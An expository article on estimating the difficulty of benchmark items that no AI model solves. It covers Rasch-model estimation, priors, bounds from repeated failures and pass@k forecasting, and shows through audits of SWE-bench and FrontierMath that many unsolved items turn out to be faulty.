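# Estimating the difficulty of generated test items that no current model can solve

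## What the difficulty of a test item means

The difficulty of a test item is how hard it is to answer correctly. Test designers usually measure it by giving the item to many test-takers and counting how many fail. This count cannot rank items that everyone fails, and a designer who generates items by computer can end up with many that no available AI model solves. The models score zero on all of these items, although some may be just beyond their ability and others far beyond it.

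An *item* is one test question or task, with a rule for deciding whether a response is correct. The *generator* is the model or program that writes the item. A *solver* is a model that attempts it, together with the model's tools and computing budget, because both change the result. For example, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on human-written mathematics problems and scored its majority answer over five attempts. Its accuracy was 86.6% at low reasoning effort and 92.0% at high, so the two settings count as two solvers. An item's *pass rate* is the share of attempts on it that succeed. An *unsolved item* is one that every tested solver has failed in every recorded attempt.

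Suppose a generator writes 100 items for a new benchmark, a standard set of items for comparing models. The designer has eight solvers attempt each item ten times. They solve 70 of the items at least once and fail all 80 attempts on each of the other 30. The designer has to decide which of those 30 to keep, and what it would mean if next year's model solved one of them, item 12, but not another, item 57. Pass rates don't help with either question because they are zero for all 30 items.

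Both conventional programs and language models can generate test items. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a program that turns a few parameters and a random seed into puzzles. In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026), the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct writes mathematics problems and then attempts them itself. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to write problems that pass a validity check, and the accepted problems have lower pass rates than the seed problems. Both language-model projects describe difficulty in terms of solvers' success, which works as long as some solver succeeds.

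Much of the research on difficulty concerns items that people wrote for exams and competitions. A person who sets a competition problem normally has a solution, but a generator may produce an item without having one, so findings about human-written items may not apply to generated ones.

### Why rate items that no model solves

One reason is that a benchmark needs items that the best models can't yet solve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They found saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks, most of them not built from templates. An unsolved item doesn't separate today's models either, but it may separate later ones. Akhtar and colleagues use the term stagnation for cases where the top models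 cluster at a low score, and they note that such a benchmark can become useful again after a change in how models work. A reserve of unsolved items is worth keeping only if some of them start to separate models in the next generation and others do so later. A designer who can't tell which items models will solve soon and which will take much longer may be keeping thirty items that will never separate any models.

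Developers also want to order training tasks by difficulty. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and there is nothing to strengthen, regardless of who wrote the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, describes a run on a task that the model could not do at all, where the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The remedy included an easier task and a curriculum, which is a sequence of tasks from easy to hard.

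Items that a model cannot solve can stay useless for a long time in ordinary training. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempt 2,000 competition-mathematics problems 64 times each, and it failed all 64 attempts on 147 of them. After 1,200 steps of ordinary training, it still failed all eight new attempts on more than three quarters of the 147. Yet when Zhu and Han trained the model on only 128 of these problems, with part of a stronger model's solution as a hint, its average results on nine benchmarks matched or beat those from training on all 2,000. Unsolved items are therefore valuable to someone who can make them solvable for the model, and it helps to know which are closest to being solved. Any such ranking may become outdated. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) examines difficulty estimates that developers compute before training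 and that become outdated as the model improves. It also reports that moving to moderately harder tasks can help, while further increases in difficulty do not reliably do so.

A first success on an unsolved item can be the first sign of a new capability, or a lucky attempt at an item that was already within reach. Zhu and Han gave the original, untrained model eight fresh attempts at each of the 147 problems, without hints, and repeated the exercise four times. On average it solved 2.2% of them, or about three problems, even though the model had not improved. A difficulty rating made beforehand helps the designer interpret such a success. If the rating put the item just beyond the old models, the success is unremarkable. If it put the item far beyond them, either the new model is much stronger or the rating was wrong.

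### Failure rate, scale position and work

"Difficulty" can mean at least three different quantities, and a designer who mixes them up will misread the thirty items.

The most familiar measure of difficulty is the **failure rate** in a stated population of solvers. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) define it as the fraction of models in a reference set that answer the item wrongly. They used eight language models and human-written problems, and they stress that the result depends on the set. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) applies the same idea to generated items, but counts a failure only if another model has first accepted the item as valid. Without this condition, a garbled question would rate as very hard.

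A claim that a test item is hard is incomplete unless it specifies the solvers and the number of attempts. On the machine-written programming tasks in *X-Coder* (2026), the best program from DeepSeek's R1-0528 passed fewer than a fifth of the test cases on 13.12% of the tasks. For GPT-5 at its high setting, the share was 3.07%. The number of attempts matters too, as Lugoloobi and colleagues point out, since a task that is hard on the first try may be much easier when several tries count. A solver with a 5% chance per attempt fails 95% of the time on a single try, but has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries.

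**Scale position** is meant to make an item's difficulty depend less on which solvers take the test. Each solver's ability and each item's difficulty are numbers on the same scale, and the difference between them determines the solver's chance of success. If the scale works, an item's difficulty stays the same when weak solvers join the test or strong ones leave it.

Difficulty can also mean the **work** an item demands, which is the number of steps, the time, or the number of possibilities a solver has to search through. Sometimes the item itself determines this, and sometimes researchers measure it on a solver. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) measured it on existing benchmarks by cutting a model's written reasoning short at every step and forcing an answer each time. The earliest point at which the answer was right was taken as the item's difficulty for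 that model. The full length of the reasoning was a poor guide to difficulty, because models often reached the right answer early (in many cases before writing any reasoning) and then kept going. The earliest-point measure is undefined for an item the model never gets right.

The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles in BeyondBench, shows how the three differ. The solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The program generates versions with 3 to 12 disks. In the classic version, where the whole stack starts on one peg, *n* disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 4,095 for twelve.

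Measured by work, the classic twelve-disk Tower of Hanoi item is difficult because it takes 4,095 moves no matter who solves it. Its failure rate, however, depends on the solvers. The method is standard textbook material, and a solver that can run code needs only a few lines to print the whole list of moves, so perhaps none of ten such solvers would fail. Without the code tool, each would have to write out all 4,095 moves without a mistake. Even if a solver got each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the other moves, the complete list would be correct in only 1.7% of attempts. On an ability scale, the item's difficulty would stay the same and the code tool would raise the solvers' ability, though whether one scale can describe solvers both with and without the tool is an open question.

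In the opposite case, an item might ask for the house number of a minor poet whose address survives only in one town's paper archive. Answering takes a single step, recall, but every solver without access to the archive will fail.

The source of the items' difficulty affects what the designer can conclude from a future success, which may not be evidence of better mathematical reasoning. If the thirty unsolved items resemble the twelve-disk puzzle, next year's model may solve them because it makes fewer slips over long outputs or has a code tool. If they resemble the archive question, it may solve them only because the archive has gone online.

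### The Rasch model

The simplest way to turn scale position into numbers is the Rasch model, after Georg Rasch of the Danish Institute of Educational Research. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, was concerned with human test-takers, but the formula is indifferent to who takes the test. For a solver of ability θ (theta) and an item of difficulty *b*, the chance of success is

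P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A solver two units above the item succeeds 88% of the time, and a solver two units below it succeeds 12% of the time. The unit is called a *logit*, short for the logarithm of the odds. *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* interprets an item's difficulty as the log odds that a test-taker at the scale's zero point fails it. The zero point is a convention, and the formula uses only differences between positions.

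An item's failure rate depends on who attempts it, even though its position on the difficulty scale stays fixed. For example, three solvers with abilities 0, 1 and 2 have a 27%, 50% and 73% chance of solving an item of difficulty 1, so the expected failure rate is 50%. Solvers with abilities 2, 3 and 4 have a 73%, 88% and 95% chance of solving the same item, which lowers the expected failure rate to about 15%.

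In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to the recorded answers of 5,000 language models on 1,319 human-written school mathematics problems, estimating all the abilities and difficulties together. They estimated that problems that require deriving a rate, ratio or percentage, rather than just applying one, were about two units harder than the rest. A solver with an 88% chance of solving a typical easier problem would have about a 50% chance of solving a typical harder one.

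An extension of the Rasch model adds a second number for each item, its discrimination, which measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this extended model to the results of 102 language models on existing benchmarks. If every discrimination is set to 1, the extended model reduces to the Rasch model.

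Hofmann and colleagues use the fitted scale to choose items by how much an answer would reveal about a solver's ability. Under the Rasch model that amount is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the solver answers correctly. It peaks at 0.25 when the item's difficulty equals the solver's ability, and falls to about 0.10 when the item is two units too hard and to less than 0.01 at five units. In their simulation of a model that improves during training, the most informative items of one benchmark shifted from very easy to very difficult. An unsolved item two units above today's best solver could therefore be among the most useful in the set after a modest advance, while one ten units above would still reveal almost nothing. But the model gives no finite estimate of an item's difficulty when every solver has failed it.

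### Comparing orderings, and what can stand in for a pass rate

A test designer would often accept the correct order of item difficulty without the exact distances between items. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when items ranked high in one ordering show no tendency to rank high or low in the other.

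Bao and colleagues compared the failure rates of eight models with difficulty ratings derived from people, on 500 problems from each of two human-written mathematics collections. The rank correlations were 0.35 and 0.54, so difficulty for people is only a moderate guide to difficulty for models. It may be a worse guide when models think longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a simple predictor to forecast GPT-OSS-20B's success from the model's internal activity before it began its answer. They compared the forecasts with how difficult the same contest problems were for the school students who had sat them. The rank correlation fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high. Both studies used human-written problems, many of which the models could solve, so they do not show how well human and model difficulty would agree on generated items that no model can solve.

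In *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025) classify measures of difficulty by whether people or language models supply them, and by whether they rest on performance or judgement. They argue that performance measures cannot be used for a problem that neither people nor models can solve. The designer with thirty unsolved items still has four substitutes for the missing pass rate. The generator, or another model, can predict how hard each item is. An analyst can estimate difficulty from features of the item, such as the number of steps it requires, based on how those features relate to difficulty among solved items. If the item belongs to a family of variants, meaning items built to one pattern that differ in a controlled respect such as size, the designer can test the easier members and extrapolate. People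 who know the subject can also read the items and judge how hard they are.

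## What a score of zero from every model shows

If every model fails an item, the item is unlikely to be easy, but the failures don't limit how difficult it could be. The Rasch model makes this precise, and it also shows why the designer can't rank thirty unsolved items by difficulty from their results alone, however careful the tests were.

### Why there is no best estimate

Suppose that five solvers have known abilities of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and that each of them attempts a new item once and fails. Statisticians commonly estimate the item's difficulty by maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a difficulty *b* is the probability of the observed results if *b* were the true value, and the estimate is the *b* that makes this probability largest. For five failures the likelihood is the product of the five chances of failing:

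L(b) = 1/(1 + e^(0 − b)) × 1/(1 + e^(0.5 − b)) × … × 1/(1 + e^(2 − b))

Every factor grows with *b*, because each solver is more likely to fail a harder item. The product is 16% at a difficulty of 2, 74% at 4, 96% at 6 and 99.9% at 10. It approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a higher difficulty always fits the data slightly better.

The equations that an estimate must satisfy also show that an unsolved item has no finite difficulty estimate. Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025) show in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* that, at the best estimate, the number of successes on an item equals the sum of the solvers' predicted chances of success. For an unsolved item that sum would have to be zero, but the Rasch model gives every solver a chance above zero at any finite difficulty. Peng and colleagues credit Fischer (1974) and Haberman (1977) with working out when a solution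 exists. Their conditions rule out items with no successes and items with no failures.

The same solvers attempted items 12 and 57 of the designer's thirty the same number of times, and always failed. The two items therefore have the same likelihood function for *b*, so the results give no evidence about which is harder.

If the item's difficulty were 1.3, five failures out of five would happen less than 5% of the time, and at lower difficulties they would be even rarer. The designer can therefore say with some confidence that the item's difficulty is above 1.3, but can't give an upper limit.

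### How the prior decides

An analyst who wants a finite number has to add an assumption. The usual one is a prior, the distribution of difficulties that the analyst considers plausible before seeing any results. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives a curve that does have a peak, and the peak is the most probable difficulty. For a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the peak lies where

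b / σ² = the sum of the solvers' chances of success at difficulty b

As *b* grows, the left-hand side grows and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the two are equal at exactly one value of *b*. That value depends heavily on σ. The table gives the result for the five solvers, first with one failure each and then with ten independent failures each. It also gives the chance that a future solver of ability 3 would succeed if the item's difficulty were exactly at the peak.

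| Standard deviation of the prior | Failures per solver | Most probable difficulty | Chance for a solver of ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 78% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.6 | 35% |
| 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 33% |
| 3 | 10 | 5.6 | 7% |

When each model has failed the item once, an analyst who assumes a narrow spread of difficulties expects the next model to solve it, while one who assumes a wide spread expects the next model to fail, even though both have the same data. Averaging over the whole curve instead of using its peak would change the percentages, but they would still depend on the prior.

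The choice of prior remains important however many failures are recorded, although more data normally makes it matter less. Ten times as many failures raise both analysts' estimates by about two units and leave them as far apart as before, and only a success can bring them together. If the failures continued indefinitely, the gap would settle at about 2.2 units, the natural logarithm of 9, which is the ratio of the two variances.

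A shared prior also produces an unreliable ranking of unsolved items. If only the solver of ability 0 had attempted the item, the narrow prior would put its difficulty at 0.4 instead of 1.7. An item that strong solvers attempted many times will rank above one that a few weak solvers attempted once, even if the second is actually harder. Items with the same record can get different ratings only if something other than the results, such as the items' features, gives them different priors.

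Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, lists eight ways to assign a value to a score of zero or a perfect score. All eight assume that whoever chose the items thought them relevant to the people taking the test, so an item that everyone fails is probably only a little too hard for them. His rule of thumb is to place the extreme value at least one logit beyond the nearest non-extreme one, and he asks for convincing justification above 1.2 logits. The assumption is reasonable for an exam that teachers wrote for their pupils, but poor for a generator whose task is to produce items that the best models fail, because those items may exceed the models' ability by any amount.

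In practice, the assumption is often built into a software setting. Linacre, in *Extreme scores*, explains that his program Winsteps leaves such items out while it estimates everything else, then adjusts their scores slightly to give them plausible values. Winsteps' *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures = 0.3* gives 0.3 points as the usual adjustment and 0.1 to 0.5 as the reasonable range. For the five solvers, counting the zero as 0.3 of a success puts the item's difficulty at 4.0 and the future solver's chance of solving it at 28%. Counting it as 0.1 gives 5.1 and 11%, and counting it as 0.5 gives 3.4 and 40%. The setting therefore acts as a prior, even if the user never thinks about priors.

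The same choice arises in studies of language models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, removed questions with identical responses before fitting the Rasch model to 172 language models on 22 existing datasets. Removing these questions has little effect on comparisons between today's models, but it discards the items that a designer is holding in reserve. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, instead used normal priors centred on zero when they fitted the model to 5,230 tasks from 17 existing benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. This gives every task a finite difficulty, but for a task that no agent solved, the prior determines how far that difficulty is above the agents' abilities.

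### What repeated failures rule out

Giving a solver more attempts at the same item does tighten the lower limit on the item's difficulty. If the solver succeeds on each attempt with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest pass rate reasonably consistent with *n* failures. The Rasch formula converts this bound into the smallest gap between the solver's ability and the item's difficulty.

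| Attempts, all failed | Pass rate could be as high as | Item lies at least this far above the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | −0.1 units |
| 10 | 26% | 1.1 units |
| 16 | 17% | 1.6 units |
| 64 | 4.6% | 3.0 units |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.8 units |

A solver that fails four times might still succeed more often than not, which is why the distance in the first row is slightly negative. The designer's eight solvers made ten attempts each, so the pass rate of the strongest could be as high as 26%. Pooling all 80 failures gives a bound of 3.7%, but that bound applies to the average pass rate of the eight solvers, and the strongest may be well above that average.

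The bound is an upper limit, and the true pass rate may be far lower. Zhu and Han's model had failed a set of human-written problems 64 times each, and with eight fresh attempts at each problem it solved 2.2% of them. At a pass rate of 4.6%, the bound, it would have solved about 31%, so using the bound as an estimate would have greatly overstated the model's chances.

The bounds can also overstate how much the designer has learned, because they depend on the attempts being independent. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) states that the formula assumes each attempt is a fresh draw with the same nonzero chance of success. Requiring a nonzero chance excludes faulty items that no response can satisfy. Independence can fail when attempts share a cause of error.

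Suppose a model misreads an item and always fails under half of its sensible wordings, but succeeds 40% of the time under the other half. Its average pass rate over wordings is then 20%. If a designer picks one wording at random and makes 16 attempts with it, all 16 fail about half the time. The table then gives an upper bound of 17%, which is below the true average. If each attempt used a new randomly chosen wording, all 16 would fail only 3% of the time. The bound still holds for the wording the designer used, but people usually want to know about more than one wording.

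Different models can also share errors, for example because they learned the same false statement from similar training text. If all five solvers in the worked example failed for one such reason, their failures provide little more evidence of difficulty than a single failure by the strongest solver. With the narrow prior, the item's estimated difficulty would then be about 0.8 instead of 1.7. A designer who adds more models with the same misconception learns almost nothing more about the item's difficulty.

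### Extrapolating over the number of attempts

When a thousand attempts are too few to produce a success, their results may still help predict the results of a million. Several groups have tried to forecast events this rare and have succeeded with sets of items, but the method is much less useful for a single unsolved item.

For any one item, the chance that *k* attempts all fail shrinks exponentially with *k*. Yet across whole sets of items, researchers had found that success rates approach 100% much more slowly, following a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) investigated this puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They confirmed both patterns, using small models from the Pythia family on 128 human-written mathematics problems, and other models on prompts designed to make them break their safety rules.

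How quickly the unsolved share falls with more attempts depends on the spread of pass rates across the set. The model soon solves the easier items, leaving those with tiny pass rates. If the density of items with pass rate *p* behaves like p^(a − 1) near zero, the share still unsolved after *k* attempts falls in proportion to k^(−a). Ten times as many attempts then cut the unsolved share to a tenth if *a* is 1, but only halve it if *a* is 0.3. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes a case where very small pass rates are so scarce that the unsolved share falls faster than any power of *k*.

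The forecast therefore depends on the pass rates nearest to zero, which sampling measures worst. With 1,000 attempts per item, a pass rate of one in 10,000 will usually look the same as one in a billion. Schaeffer and colleagues count the items whose pass rates are too small to measure, then choose a distribution that puts the same share of items in that range. This method accounts for the number of unsolved items but doesn't estimate a pass rate for each one.

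Kazdan and colleagues improved the forecast by fitting a flexible curve, the beta distribution, directly to the number of successes on each item. They tested it on sets of 100 to 200 existing problems and prompts with 10,000 recorded attempts each, using a small part of the results to predict the rest. Their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods. The most common earlier method, which extends a straight line on a logarithmic plot, often predicted success rates above 100%. One reason is that the slope at small numbers of attempts may differ from the slope at larger numbers. Even with 10,000 attempts per item, Kazdan and colleagues could not resolve pass rates below one in 10,000.

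A fitted beta distribution also implies an estimate for every item. If the distribution has parameters α and β, an item with no success in *n* attempts has an expected pass rate of α / (α + β + n). With α = 0.5, β = 5 and 100 attempts, that is 0.47% for items 12 and 57 and every other item with the same record. The designer could reasonably forecast how many of the thirty items another thousand attempts would solve, but the method can't predict which ones.

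Even that forecast needs the 70 solved items. If the designer fits the distribution to the 30 unsolved items alone, the likelihood keeps rising as α shrinks towards zero, where almost every pass rate is zero. The unsolved items therefore give no usable estimate for the whole set, just as a single unsolved item gives none for itself. Using the solved items also assumes that all 100 belong to one smooth distribution. This is plausible for a generator that varies its items gradually but doubtful for one that mixes easy arithmetic with open research questions, and evidence from human-written problems can't establish whether it holds for either.

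A language model assigns a probability to every text it might produce, so an analyst with access to those probabilities can compute the chance of a specified output, such as a particular correct answer, even if the model has never produced it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to forecast undesired outputs. From a small set of machine-written requests, they took the ten most likely to produce the output and extrapolated to sets up to a thousand times larger, with useful though imperfect accuracy. The new requests had to come from the same source as the old ones.

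An unsolved item usually offers no such starting point. The analyst would need to know a correct answer, which the generator may not have supplied. Even a known answer isn't enough if the model reasons before it replies, because the model's chance of giving that answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it. The forecast by Jones and colleagues concerns the riskiest requests in a large collection, whereas the designer wants to know about one particular item that no model has solved.

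The direct remedy is to keep sampling until an item yields a success. Kazdan and colleagues suggest always giving the next attempt to the item with the fewest successes, with ties going to the item with the fewest attempts so far. One success in 10,000 attempts would put an item roughly 9 units above the solver, though with a wide margin of error. Each further unit of difficulty multiplies the expected number of attempts by about 2.7, so sampling can separate the easiest unsolved items from the rest but can't order the rest.

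### Tools, budgets and prompts

A model that scored zero on an item can later solve it without further training if it gets more attempts, a new tool or a better prompt. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving an item on each attempt. Sixteen attempts will almost certainly all fail, but a thousand have a 63% chance of including a success. A new tool or a better prompt might raise the model's ability by 3 units, which multiplies its odds of success by about 20 and raises its pass rate to 2%. A hundred attempts would then have an 86% chance of including a success.

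How close a model seems to solving an item over repeated attempts is no guide to how close it would be with a tool. On the twelve-disk Tower of Hanoi, a model that works without a code tool and gets each move right 99% of the time has about one chance in a billion billion of listing all the moves correctly, so no practical number of attempts would help. With a code tool, the same model may solve the item on the first try.

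A model might also solve an item by learning from its earlier failures. For example, it can run its program, read the error message and try again, or criticise its last answer. Kazdan and colleagues exclude these methods from their forecasts because the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. The table of bounds doesn't cover them either, since a thousand independent failures are little evidence of how a model would do in the tenth round of a process where each round builds on the last.

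A reported zero should therefore come with its test conditions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes them for a benchmark of open research problems proposed by mathematicians. When the benchmark launched in July 2026, Epoch AI ran each model four times per problem, with a limit of one million output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) and access to Python, a command line and web search. It also planned to try techniques from recent AI discoveries in mathematics, which suggests that its standard set-up might not bring out everything the models can do. Some of the problems may have no solution. For those that do, a zero from a given model means four failures under these conditions, and the 53% bound applies.

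Estimates on a fitted scale still depend on the test conditions. Krsteski and Meyer point out that an agent's estimated ability can include the effects of its tools and its scaffold, the software that connects the model to the task. A task's estimated difficulty can likewise include the effect of an overly strict checker. If every agent in the fit lacked a tool that some items require, those items will appear more difficult, and they may drop from the top of the scale within a day of someone adding the tool.

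### The top of the scale in a recent benchmark

*CWE-bench*, named after the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software flaw, shows these problems in a current benchmark. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) made its 250 tasks by inserting vulnerabilities into real open-source software. An agent must find and repair the flaw without being told what it is. Each task has a reference repair that passes the checks, so every task has a solution, unlike many generated items.

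Eleven agents made four attempts at each task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 67% of its attempts, and 230 of the 250 tasks were solved by at least one agent. All 44 attempts at each of the other 20 tasks failed, for a total of 880 failures. Each attempt had a one-hour limit and no internet access, and it counted as a failure if the model's provider declined a request, for example because of a safety filter. Some of the 880 failures may therefore be due to a refusal or the time limit.

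Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to all the results and estimate that 66 tasks lie above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that the agent has less than a 50% chance of solving each one under the fitted model. Because every agent made the same number of attempts at every task, the fit ranks tasks by their total number of successes. The 20 unsolved tasks must therefore be among the 66. Each of the other 46 has at least one success, so the results are enough to estimate the difficulty of most of the 66.

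Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeats the fit on new datasets drawn at random from the original one. Over 300 refits, the number of tasks above the strongest agent had a 95% interval of 48 to 78. That range is wide for a set of 250 because some tasks are near the dividing line and the agents' abilities are uncertain. A task with 44 failures and no successes has no successes in any resampled dataset either, so the unsolved tasks' own difficulty adds nothing to the range, and the bootstrap can't measure how uncertain that difficulty is.

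The chart by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues nevertheless shows the unsolved tasks as hollow circles at finite difficulties. Maximum likelihood alone can't produce those positions, and the paper names no prior or adjustment that would. The count of 66 would be the same under almost any reasonable choice of prior or adjustment, because it requires only that the unsolved tasks lie above the best agent. But the distance from that agent to a hollow circle depends on a convention of the fitting procedure, and so does any prediction from that distance about which model generation will solve the task. The 20 unsolved tasks also can't be ranked by difficulty from these results, because every agent failed all of them.

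## Telling a hard item from a faulty or impossible one

Some of the designer's thirty unsolved items may not be difficult. An item that every solver fails may be hard, meaning that it has a solution the solvers can't yet find. But its answer key or grader (the program or person that checks responses) may also be wrong, its statement may leave out something a solver needs, or it may have no solution.

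Arithmetic has simple examples of hard, faulty and impossible items. An item that gives the product of two 300-digit primes and asks for the primes is hard, but it has a solution, and a generator that chose the primes already has it. An item that asks for the smallest prime above 100 is easy, but every good solver will fail it if the key gives 103 instead of 101. Nobody can work out how long a train takes at 80 kilometres an hour if the item omits the distance. A request for three consecutive whole numbers that add up to 100 is impossible to meet, because such a sum is always a multiple of three.

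Only the item about the product of primes has a difficulty in the Rasch model's sense. Under that model, a solver's chance of success approaches 100% as its ability grows. On the item whose key gives 103, a stronger solver is no more likely to match the key, and may be less likely, because it makes fewer mistakes. If the designer gives this item a very high difficulty instead of removing it, the scale wrongly predicts that a strong enough model will pass it.

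### Why faults collect among unsolved items

When a designer keeps only the items that every model fails, most of them may be faulty even if few of the original items were. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, 100 of them faulty, and every model fails all the faulty ones. If every model also fails the same 45 (5%) of the 900 sound items, the designer keeps 145 items, of which 100 (69%) are faulty.

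In general, if a share *f* of all items is faulty and the solvers all fail a share *u* of the sound ones, the faulty share of the unsolved items is

f / (f + (1 − f) × u)

| Sound items that all solvers fail | 2% of all items faulty | 10% faulty | 30% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 18% | 46% |
| 20% | 9% | 36% | 68% |
| 5% | 29% | 69% | 90% |
| 1% | 67% | 92% | 98% |

The share of unsolved items that are faulty rises as models improve, because models solve more of the sound items while the faulty ones stay unsolved. If a designer keeps a reserve of unsolved items for several years, a growing share of it will be faulty unless someone checks it. In the designer's present set, 30 of 100 items are unsolved, so if 10% of the whole set were faulty, 10 of those 30 would be faulty.

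Training can raise a generator's fault rate. If developers reward the generator whenever solvers fail, a faulty item earns the same reward as a hard one and is much easier to write. Two of the generation projects described earlier require items to pass a validity check, but this helps only with the faults the check catches.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, tested models on 73 multiple-choice questions that people wrote for statistics exams. The researchers checked by hand every question that at most one model answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys. The others were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models couldn't see.

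Anthropic's practical guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* offers a rule of thumb that a task is probably broken if a frontier model fails it in all of 100 attempts. The guide gives no figures to support this. It covers tests that developers build around work they expect an agent to do, where *u* is likely to be small. The rule fits less well when a generator is meant to write items that the best models can't solve.

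### Audits of programming tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from problem reports in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, and succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

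The reviewers found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults in the tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered functions missing from the description. For one of these tasks, the description covers a single bug, but the tests also check the fixes for two others. Another 5.1% had other faults.

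OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate among those 138 tasks doesn't estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks had no such faults, the rate for all 500 would be 16%. A task qualified even if o3 solved it in some runs, and faults may be more common still among tasks that it never solved.

When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and only 500 remained. At least 82 of those 500 were still faulty.

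A model can sometimes solve a faulty task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes for Django, the web framework used in the task. A first success on an unsolved item can therefore be evidence of memory rather than ability.

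OpenAI later screened all 731 public tasks in a similar benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whether or not models had failed them. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, with five software engineers per task, 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true rate may be higher.

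The gap between the two counts suggests that deciding whether a task statement is incomplete is partly a matter of judgement. The agents could read the surrounding code to see whether it settled an ambiguity, and a task counted as underspecified only if a solver couldn't reasonably infer what the tests required. Some broken tasks also look easy instead of hard, sometimes because their tests are too lenient to catch incomplete work. Frontier models reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 27.4% to 34.1% of its tasks are broken, then at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark consists of broken tasks that a model passed.

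Many of the mismatches arose because people wrote the descriptions and tests in both benchmarks for their own projects, not as test items. A generator that writes a statement and its tests together may avoid such mismatches, or it may make the same mistake in both.

### The correction of FrontierMath

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems to test AI, and the benchmark's published error rate rose sharply as reviewers checked more closely. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that experts had reviewed every problem. Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20.

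By October 2025, models had solved at least once 165 of the 290 private FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which exclude the hardest group. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimated that further runs of those models would raise the share solved to at most 70%. It assumed that another 10% of the problems were faulty and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time.

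That conclusion depended on the assumed fault rate. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and most of the flags were probably valid. If a third of the problems were faulty instead of a tenth, the 20% would disappear. Both figures were rough, but most of the problems that seemed too hard for current models could have been faulty.

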